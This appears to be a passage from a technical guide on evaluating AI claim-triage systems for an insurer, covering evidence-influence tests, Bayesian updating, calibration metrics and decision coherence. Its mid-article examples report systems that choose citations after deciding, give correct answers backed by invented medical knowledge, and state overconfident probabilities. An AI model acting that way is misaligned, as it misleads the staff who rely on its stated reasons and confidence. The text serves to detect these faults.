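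An answer can be fully supported by its citation and still be wrong, for example if the system accurately quotes an outdated policy. Among the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, those whose citations best supported their claims did not reach more accurate verdicts. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* found no significant link between a valid citation and a correct answer for any of three models, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

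The automatic checker makes mistakes too. Two members of Zhang's team labelled 70 of the claims by hand, and the checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Two other language models judged the full set and agreed less well with the checker (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 and 0.65). Even modest errors can distort a score. If 80% of a system's claims have full support, and the checker wrongly rejects 10% of those and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest, the score will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. The insurer should have specialists check a random sample of claims, including ones that the checker passed.

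### Changing the evidence to see if the decision changes

A citation can be accurate even if the cited evidence played no part in the decision. Suppose the system refers a claim because of the regional office's header, then searches the file for support and quotes the radiologist's letter in its memo. The letter exists, the quotation is exact and it supports what the memo says, so the system passes every check described so far. Zhang and colleagues showed how easily this can happen when they had another model search for extra quotations to support sentences that were already finished. The share of fully supported Opus 5 claims rose from 37% to 85% without any change to the answers.

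A system can cite evidence that had no effect on its decision, and reading the citations more carefully won't reveal this. The evaluator has to test evidence influence, which is whether changing a piece of evidence changes the decision. The evaluator can remove the item, reverse what it says, or replace it with a similar item from another file. They then rerun the system on each edited file and count the decisions that differ from the original.

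Suppose the insurer takes 100 claims that two systems, C and D, both referred because, according to their memos, a medical letter reported a serious injury. The numbers of changed decisions might look like this:

| Change to the file | Expected effect on the decision | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | None | 3 | 3 |
| Office header replaced | None | 4 | 46 |
| Medical letter removed | Often changes | 71 | 5 |
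| Medical letter reversed to report no injury | Nearly always changes | 90 | 6 |

The first row shows the variation to expect by chance. System C responds to the letter and ignores the header. System D does the opposite, although its memos may quote the letter perfectly. If the evaluator reverses the letter and D still refers the claim, but now cites a different document as the reason, the evaluator has strong grounds to suspect that D chooses its citations after making the decision. The evaluator needs further tests to find out whether D's written explanation mentions what actually drove the decision.

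Published experiments have often made cruder changes, such as swapping or removing the images in the exam questions. Vach and colleagues took away all the documents at once. GPT-4o-mini answered 57.6% of the guideline questions correctly with the search tool and 20.0% without it. The documents clearly mattered, but this comparison cannot show which passage affected which answer. The model could also answer 17 of the 85 questions from what it had learned in training, so a citation on those answers might have been unnecessary.

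A system can answer correctly and still cite invented knowledge. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had models infer from descriptions of epileptic seizures where in the brain they began. Clinical experts who read the models' reasoning found that some correct predictions came with invented medical knowledge and inaccurate citations. The models were from 2024 or earlier, but an evaluator who scored only the predictions would find the same fault just as hard to see in a current model.

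A system may use a piece of evidence and still make the same decision without it. If the hospital's discharge summary mentions the same fracture as the radiologist's letter, removing the letter alone should change nothing, so the evaluator has to remove the two documents separately and then together. The action threshold can also hide an effect. A letter that lowers the probability from 60% to 30% has a large influence, but both figures are well above the insurer's 9% threshold, so the system should refer the claim either way. The evaluator should therefore record the stated probability as well as the action on every run.

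Editing a file can also make it unrealistic. If the letter now reports a healthy spine but the file still contains a surgeon's invoice for repairing a fracture, the system may reasonably rely on the invoice, or refer the claim because the contradiction looks like fraud. Removing a letter that the file's index still lists creates a similar problem. Whoever edits the file has to update every document the change affects, and a specialist who hasn't seen the original should then decide the right action.

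Many edits will fail this check. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues changed only the correct option in each of 100 medical exam questions, replacing it with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert reviewed every question and approved only 68. Editing a 60-page claims file can go wrong in many more ways. The insurer can avoid some of them by swapping in a genuine letter from a similar claimant whose scan was clear, or by comparing pairs of real claims that differ mainly in the decisive item. Real pairs look natural, but they differ in other ways too, so they give weaker evidence about what caused a change in the decision.

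### Moving the probability by the right amount

A system that responds to evidence may still respond too much or too little. Bayes' rule gives the right amount. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim needs review than if it doesn't. Of the insurer's 1,000 claims, 100 need review, so before anyone reads a claim's file, the probability that it needs review is 10% and the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose solicitors' letters arrive with 45% of the claims that need review and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio for a letter is 45% / 5% = 9, so the odds for a claim with a letter are 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50%.

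Counting claims gives the same answer. Of the 100 claims that need review, 45 have a letter, and so do 45 of the other 900, so half of all claims with a letter need review. The absence of a letter is also evidence. Of the 910 claims without one, 55 need review, which is 6% and below the 9% threshold. If the system has no other evidence, it should therefore refer only the claims with a letter.

People sometimes answer 90% because they look at the ratio of 9 to 1 and forget how few claims need review. To test for this mistake, the evaluator asks the system for a probability before and after adding the letter, and compares the change with the calculation. Small deviations don't matter, because with only 90 letters to learn from, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

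Models are getting better at calculating how evidence should change a probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in worlds of fictional proteins, so that they could not rely on what they had learned in training, and compared their probabilities with the exact Bayesian answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models got the exact answer in the simpler worlds and remained consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct answer even where no exact formula exists.

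In that experiment, the prompt supplied the starting probabilities and the rules linking evidence to proteins. An insurer has to estimate these from incomplete records of past claims or ask specialists. Items of evidence also overlap. If the solicitor sends the same letter by email and by post, a system that counts it twice will go from 50% to 90%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) discusses a correction that gives items less weight when they depend on one another.

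Some checks work even when nobody knows the right likelihood ratio. The evaluator could ask the system to estimate how often the letter accompanies each kind of claim, then see whether its final probability follows from those estimates. This checks only consistency, so a system can pass and still be badly wrong if its estimates are poor. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two models' final probabilities largely matched those calculated from their own estimates. But in another experiment in the paper, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means that the evidence could never occur if the hypothesis were false, so one such item should make the system certain.

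Another check uses the fact that a rational forecaster cannot predict the direction of its next revision. If the system gives a group of claims a 60% probability after the first document, and its average probability for them drops to 40% after the second, the 60% was too high. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this idea to models choosing experiments and found that they overreacted to new data. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, revised its beliefs by about the right amount early in a series of games but by too little later. An insurer should therefore test long files as well as short ones.

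### Script concordance tests

Medical schools use the script concordance test to assess how students respond to new information. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes the format. Each question gives a short case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then a new finding. The student rates how the finding affects that option on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no effect.

There is no single correct answer, so the score depends on how a panel of experts answered. As *A digital recipe for enhancing clinical reasoning* explains, an answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, then +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 0.5 and 0 earns 0.17.

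McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, put 750 such questions to four models. GPT-4o did best, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the ten question sets but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. The published version covered ten models, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that the best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 67.8%. The models chose the ends of the scale too often and often failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. Models tuned for reasoning were especially prone to strong answers. All of these models are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but it is worth checking new systems for the same errors.

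An insurer could write similar questions with its claims specialists. A question might describe the back injury, propose a referral, and add that the claimant went back to heavy lifting two days after the accident. About a quarter of the questions should add something irrelevant, such as a change of address, to test whether the system's assessment stays the same.

The main weakness of script concordance scoring is that it measures agreement with a panel, which can be wrong. In the example above, the three experts who chose +2 would each get half a point, even if they turned out to be right. The scale is also too coarse to check a probability. A +1 could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 10% to 50%, and only the first leaves much doubt about whether the claim is worth a specialist's time. Where the insurer has enough past claims to calculate a likelihood ratio, it should use that ratio and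 keep script concordance questions for evidence too rare or varied to tally.

### Conflicting and unreliable evidence

Bayes' rule also applies when two documents support opposite conclusions. Suppose the file contains the solicitor's letter and a note that the claimant is back at heavy work, and that such notes are three times as common among claims that don't need review. If the two documents are independent, the odds that the claim needs review are 1/9 × 9 × 1/3 = 1/3, or a probability of 25%. The claim should still go to a specialist. A system that read the note last and used only that document would give 3.6% and not refer the claim.

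The order of the documents should not change the final probability, so an evaluator can test for order effects without knowing any likelihood ratios. Models sometimes fail this test. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) asked models for the probability of a conviction as evidence arrived in rounds. On the whole, their answers were close to Bayes' rule, but the probability fell sharply when weak evidence of guilt followed strong evidence, although it should have risen slightly. A claims system with this fault could judge a fractured vertebra less serious because the next page mentions a mild headache.

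The evaluator can test how the system treats unreliable sources by keeping a statement the same and changing who makes it. "The patient has no lasting injury" should count for more in a report from the treating doctor than in an email from the other driver. If the system's probability falls equally in both cases, it is ignoring the source. The evaluator is looking for effects like the one seen in ChatGPT Health, whose recommendations sometimes shifted after a patient repeated a friend's opinion of the symptoms.

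Sometimes all the evidence is present but doesn't settle the case. Chatrath and colleagues gave their systems a separate verdict for this, "medically ambiguous", to distinguish it from missing evidence, where another document could help. The verdict applies to the kidney question if the patient is already on long-term dialysis, since creatinine then no longer shows how well the kidneys work. Depending on the system, only 26% to 65% of the cases called ambiguous were ambiguous according to the reference answers.

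Those reference answers are uncertain, because they came mostly from a majority vote of three AI models. When two clinicians independently reviewed 25 of the cases, they gave the same verdict on 80%. For claims with conflicting evidence, the evaluator can check whether the system's probability falls within the range of the specialists' individual judgements. If one specialist says 20% and another says 40%, the evaluator has no basis for marking 30% as an error, but can fairly object to 3% or 95%.

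## Testing whether stated confidence can be trusted

If the insurer's system gives a claim a 5% probability of needing review, the claim falls below the 9% threshold and no specialist sees it. A language model can produce a number like 5% for any claim, with or without a good basis, so the evaluator has to compare these probabilities with how often the claims did need review.

The evaluator must first decide what the number should describe. The insurer needs the system to state the probability that a claim needs review, which is different from its confidence, the probability that its own answer is right. Suppose the system gives a claim a 15% probability of needing review and correctly refers it. If someone asks how confident it is in its recommendation, it could reasonably answer 15% (the chance that the claim needs review) or 95% (the chance that referring it was sensible).

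A model's probabilities for specific outcomes can be better calibrated than its rating of its overall confidence. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for both, using the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in football matches. The outcome probabilities broadly matched how often the results occurred. The confidence ratings helped separate better forecasts from worse ones, as the most confident group was right 73.1% of the time and the least confident group 49.8%. However, the ratings could not be read as probabilities of being right.

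### Five ways to obtain a probability

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. This works with any model that answers in text, including commercial models whose internals are secret, and it adds only a few words to the output. The evaluator can ask for the number along with the answer or in a second request. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models generally gave better confidence estimates after solving a problem than before, especially in mathematics and logic.

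A model's stated confidence depends partly on how the request for it is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, then kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in different words. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed an 80% threshold. The insurer should therefore keep the wording fixed as part of the system's configuration.

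Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. If eight of ten runs give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. This method also needs only text output, though ten runs take ten times as much computation as one. It exposes unstable answers but misses errors the model makes consistently. Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, and all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

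A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and internally calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probabilities of the option letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If A has 0.60 and the other three letters have 0.20 between them, the confidence in A is 0.60/0.80, or 75%. This takes no extra runs, but many commercial providers don't disclose these probabilities. It also works poorly for free text, because the probability may be split among different ways of phrasing the same fact.

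Repeated sampling and token probabilities can both mislead if the evaluator applies them to the system's choice of action. A system that follows the 9% threshold perfectly will always refer a claim with a 15% probability of needing review. Ten runs would agree, and the token probability of "refer" would be close to 100%. The evaluator has to apply these methods to the question of whether the claim needs review.

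A trained probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and estimates whether the model's answer is right. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on models that forecast news events. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals. In their experiments on two of the models, it also required about 10,000 answers with known outcomes. Once built, a probe adds little computation to each case.

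The reasoning that a model writes before answering can also help predict whether its answer is right. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain five small models were at each token of their reasoning. They summarised the resulting curve by its slope, how closely it followed a straight line, and its average level near the start, middle and end. They then trained a classifier on these features to predict whether the final answer would be right. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less linearly in correct solutions. The method ignores what the text means and needs token probabilities, and one of its three uncertainty measures also needs the model's weights. Its main advantage is that it can flag a probable error before the model has finished.

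*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another. The evaluator should test the signal that the insurer will use.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose systems E and F each make 100 recommendations and get 70 right. System E states 70% confidence every time. System F states 90% confidence in 70 of its recommendations, of which 63 are right, and 23.3% in the other 30, of which 7 are right.

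A calibration curve shows whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The evaluator sorts the cases into bins by confidence. Each bin is a point on a graph, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. System E has one point and System F has two, and all three are on the diagonal.

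Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of right answers in the bin and conf_b is the average confidence. Both systems have an ECE of 0.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result:

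Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the confidence in case i, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. For System E, 70 cases contribute (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 each and 30 contribute (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 each, so its score is 0.21. For System F, the average is 0.09 over the 70 confident cases and about 0.179 over the other 30, so its score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.179, or about 0.117.

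The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ × P(p_right = p_wrong)

An area under the ROC curve of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. System F has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 63 × 23 = 1,449 of them, and 602 are ties, which count as half. The area is therefore (1,449 + 301)/2,100, or 0.83. Every pair is a tie for System E, so its area is 0.5.

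| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 30 least confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | About 9 |
| F | 0 | 0.117 | 0.83 | 23 |

The last column shows that with System F, the insurer's staff can find 23 of the 30 errors by checking 30 cases. With System E, they would have to pick 30 cases at random.

ECE alone can even rank a useless system above a useful one. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task on which half the answers are right. A method that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one separates them perfectly but has an ECE of 0.25, while a method that assigns 50% to every answer has an ECE of 0. The Brier score ranks these two methods correctly, but it also depends on how often the system is right. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states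 95% confidence scores 0.0475, better than System F, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers to check. An evaluator should report all three measures, and compare Brier scores only between systems tested on the same cases.

The same formulas work for the insurer's stated probabilities if y_i is 1 when the claim needed review. Studies often use ten bins of equal width, which would put the insurer's 9% threshold inside the first bin, from 0% to 10%. Suppose that bin holds 200 claims with a stated probability of 2%, of which 20 need review, and 200 claims at 8%, of which none do. The average stated probability and the true share are both 5%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet one in ten of the claims marked 2% needed a specialist and never got one. The insurer should use narrow bins around its threshold, with enough claims in each to estimate the true rate well. System F's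 7 right answers out of 30, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 12% to 41%.

Calibration tests also need outcomes for claims that the system didn't refer. Since these usually go unexamined, specialists have to review a random sample of them. Even then, nobody learns the true probability for any single claim. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating case memos from a known random process, so every case has an exact probability to compare with the model's. The memos follow fixed templates, so they are much tidier than a real claims file.

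### Results from 2026

In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the model chose an answer and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it was right. Each model answered the whole set three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

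| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

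The last column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score of a system like E that gives the same number every time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini was right more often, while Claude's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's numbers scored no better than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scored much worse, because nearly all were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answer was right. Flash-Lite was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models, which all did better, so an insurer can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration.

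These companies have since released newer models, and results on 200 deliberately odd questions are weak evidence of how models would handle insurance claims. The study's treatment of missing answers is still worth copying. Several models refused to quote from copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions.

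Studies disagree about which method gives the best confidence scores. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence that each model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for agreement among samples. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found almost the reverse for calibration in 23 open models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, and stated confidence was worst. The models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes gave less than 25% on questions with four options, although a blind guess would be right 25% of the time.

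Model size may explain part of the difference. Terranova and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and found that calibration improved with size. The kind of question matters too. Token probabilities did better than confidence expressed in words on questions with answer options, but slightly worse on a sample of questions without them. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine errors per model to analyze.

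Asking a model to check its own answer has equally mixed results. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this with a token-probability baseline on small, older models. On science questions, self-checking raised one model's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89. On questions about common misconceptions, it lowered another's from 0.56 to 0.36, so that model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

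Probes mostly improve calibration. When the main forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. The probe ranked forecasts about as well as the stated numbers (AUROC 0.76 for both) but reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.093 to 0.044. For another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the ECE fell from 0.287 to 0.054. The main model's probe was less well calibrated on questions from a news source outside its training data, with an ECE of 0.140, but the stated numbers were still worse, at 0.178.

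Signals in the reasoning text can help predict whether an answer is correct, but their accuracy varies by task and model. On school mathematics problems, Grünefeld and colleagues predicted correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.81, and reached 0.80 using only the first 300 tokens. On logic puzzles, the same method's AUROC ranged from 0.80 for one model to 0.52, barely better than chance, for another.

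Errors in the answer key can distort any of these results. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent mistake by hand, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. If a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence but the key marks it wrong, the model looks overconfident. Before an insurer concludes that its system is overconfident, specialists should recheck the claims where the system was most confident but apparently wrong.

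### Confidence across languages

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages on professionally translated exam questions. Across seven open models, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The models' stated confidence scored lower, at 0.71 and 0.54 respectively. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English.

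The gap could mean that the models are worse at judging their own answers in the African languages, or that the questions are harder for them in those languages. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same in English and the African languages, the gap almost disappeared, because the models also judged their answers to those English questions poorly. When Grimbly compared questions of equal difficulty in English, most of the gap remained. But accuracy was still lower in the African languages, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

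If an insurer sets a confidence threshold using English claims and applies it to claims in Swahili, staff may trust many wrong answers.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with one that fits past results. If 20% of the claims to which the system gave a 5% chance of needing review turned out to need it, the insurer can treat a stated 5% as 20%. Claims with a stated 5% are then above the 9% threshold and go to a specialist.

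Platt scaling does this with a smooth formula:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The evaluator multiplies the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of each stated probability by a and adds b, choosing a and b to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. An a below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, a stated 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3). Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down together. Temperature scaling adjusts only a. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. It corrects irregular errors better but needs more data. With any of these methods, the evaluator should fit the correction on one set of claims and test it on another.

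A correction like this fixes systematic overconfidence or underconfidence but not poor ranking. Cases with equal confidence before the correction still have equal confidence afterward, and a lower-ranked case never moves above a higher-ranked one, so no such formula could turn System E into System F. When Grimbly applied Platt scaling to the African languages, the ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the ranking within each language did not change. The models would still have had to decline more than nine in ten questions to match their English error rate.

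Recalibrating on all claims together can also hide errors in subgroups. Suppose the system gives 400 claims an 8% probability of needing review, and 32 of them do, so the calibration looks perfect. But only 6 of the 300 car claims need review (2%), compared with 26 of the 100 medical claims (26%). The insurer should therefore refer all the medical claims and none of the car claims. At a stated 8%, it refers none of either type and misses all 32 claims that need review. A separate correction for each type would fix this and improve the overall ranking, because it would move the medical claims above the car claims. Each type needs enough past cases for its correction to be reliable.

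The insurer also has to check calibration again after any update, because training can change what a model is able to do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. The simplest training method left the models with about a third of their original performance in mathematics on average. In one model the researchers tracked during training, the decisions increasingly matched what it could solve before training, while its actual ability declined. They therefore measured each model's ability again after training and judged its decisions against the new measurement.

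Their results also include a real case like the claims example. After another kind of training, one model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself and could solve 81.8%. The totals almost match, but the model was wrong on 21% of its decisions about whether to solve a problem itself.

### Uncertainty expressed in words

Many systems write "this claim is unlikely to need review" instead of giving a number. The evaluator can test such phrases too, by collecting all the claims the system described this way and counting how many needed review.

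Models seem to interpret probability phrases much as people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models gave for eleven such phrases with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did and gave similar values, though usually somewhat higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. Some people take that word to mean almost no chance, and others about even odds.

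Using the words accurately is harder. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. For "almost certain" it was 0.68, while people take the phrase to mean 0.92. For "very likely" it was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for people, and lower than the 0.71 for "I think". The value for "likely" was 0, which is hard to believe as a success rate, so the order of the phrases is probably more informative than the exact values. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a similar weakness in this year's leading models. They typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 means that a model's wording matches how consistently it gives the same answer, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated.

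Readers add uncertainty when they interpret phrases that express confidence. Terranova and colleagues asked about ten people per language what range of confidence they took various phrases to express. The typical English range was 23 percentage points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. An accurate translation of a memo may therefore convey a different risk from the original.

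Words are also too coarse for the insurer. Most people would call both an 8% and a 15% chance "unlikely", but a claim at 8% should stay with the ordinary staff and one at 15% should go to a specialist. The system should record the number and use it to decide referrals. If the staff find words easier to read, software can choose the phrase from the recalibrated number and print both, as in "unlikely (15%)".

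## Testing whether the action follows from the stated probability and the costs

Suppose the insurer's system gives a claim a 20% probability of needing review, then closes it without one. If missing a needed review is ten times as bad as doing a needless one, the system should review any claim with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%, so closing this claim is an error. It is still an error if the claim turns out to be routine, as about four in five such claims will if the 20% estimate is right.

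An evaluator can find this kind of error using only the system's stated probability, its action and the insurer's costs, without knowing how any claim turned out.

### Changing only the costs

The evaluator first gives the system the evidence and asks for the probability that the claim needs review, without mentioning any action or cost. In a new conversation, the evaluator gives it the same evidence and the costs, and asks for a decision. The evaluator then repeats the decision request with different costs and wording, keeping the evidence identical.

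The new conversation matters because a model that can see its earlier number may behave differently. In a study of the preferences implied by medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues found that a single set of costs could explain 75% of the decisions made by GPT-5 with high reasoning. When they added the model's own probability to the decision prompt, a single set explained all of them. If the insurer's system doesn't normally show the model this number, showing it during the test will make the system look more consistent than it is in normal use.

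The evaluator should also ask for the probability several times, because the answers vary. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before them. Two conversations about the same claim can therefore produce different probabilities even when the costs have no influence.

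### Separating a shifted probability from a wrong action

Yamin and colleagues turned this procedure into two measures in their work on training coherent decision-makers. They average five answers to get a reference probability p from the evidence alone. With each decision, the model also states a probability, p′. Belief distortion error is the average distance between the two:

belief distortion error = (1/N) × Σ |p′_i − p_i|

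Belief-conditional decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability stated alongside them. If the model states a probability of 20% and the threshold for acting is 9%, failing to act is an error.

Here is how one claim might look, with a reference probability of 20%:

| Cost of a needless review | Cost of a missed review | Threshold | Probability stated with the decision | Action | Fault |
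|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 20% | Refer | None |
| 1 | 10, in other words | 9% | 20% | Close | Action contradicts the probability |
| 1 | 10, as a bet | 9% | 5% | Close | Probability has shifted |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% | Close | None |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 5% | Close | Probability has shifted |

The belief distortion error is (0 + 0 + 15 + 0 + 15)/5, or 6 percentage points, and the belief-conditional decision error is one in five. The system wrongly closes the claim in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the third row, its action follows from the 5% it stated, and the fault is that the probability changed from 20% to 5% although the evidence had not changed.

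Some of the 6 points may be chance, since a model that samples its answers would not give exactly the same number twice. Yamin and colleagues estimate how large the error would be from sampling alone:

noise floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of the probabilities stated with a decision when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, and σ_A is the spread of those stated from the evidence alone. The division by 5 accounts for averaging five answers, and √(2/π), about 0.8, converts a standard deviation into an average distance for a bell-shaped distribution. If both spreads are 5 points, the floor is 0.8 × √(25 + 5), or about 4.4 points. The researchers remove the floor by subtracting squares, because the squares of independent errors add. In the claims example, the excess is √(6² − 4.4²), or about 4 points. One claim is far too few for this calculation, and the evaluator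 would need a few hundred.

### Six small models on 200 cases

Yamin and colleagues drew ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, in fields such as lending, medicine, education and machine maintenance, and rewrote the data as prose. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which set thresholds from 9% to 91%, and with eight ways of describing the choice. A model might have to decide whether to intervene, buy insurance, place a bet or buy a contract, or to choose between a flat fee and a payment that depended on the event. Two descriptions gave only the relative size of the costs or rewards, not the amounts. The threshold never appeared in the prompt, but the model could calculate it from the figures. The researchers ran each combination twice, which produced 16,000 decisions for each style of prompt.

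The tests covered six small models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, each with at most 12 billion parameters. Organisations use models of this size when their data can't leave the premises or when larger models cost too much.

Before any extra training, each model contradicted its own stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions when it had to answer directly. The upper end of that range is no better than chance. The larger models did hardly any better than the smaller ones. Mentioning the payoffs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points beyond the noise floor, although the evidence was the same.

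Step-by-step reasoning helped the more capable models. When the prompt instructed models to estimate the probability and compare expected values, the error rate fell to 5% to 8% for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models. The other three still made errors on 15% to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples. An insurer that turns off reasoning to save money could therefore make the system much less able to apply the insurer's costs to its decisions.

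### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on examples that each paired a model's own reference probability with the action that followed from it. They never used the true outcome as a target, so the training taught the models to act on their estimates but did not aim to improve those estimates.

Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced the decision error for every model, and the improvement carried over to subjects not in the training data. For five of the six models, the error on new subjects was within 3 points of the error on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower.

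Models did worse on descriptions of the choice that were new to them. When the training data left out an entire type, such as the one covering betting and trading, models that answered directly still made errors on 16% to 43% of those decisions. Training on step-by-step calculations brought the error rate on familiar descriptions below 2% for the three more capable models. But on a type missing from training, three of the six models did worse than they had with step-by-step prompts and no training. They had probably learned the calculation partly as a set of templates.

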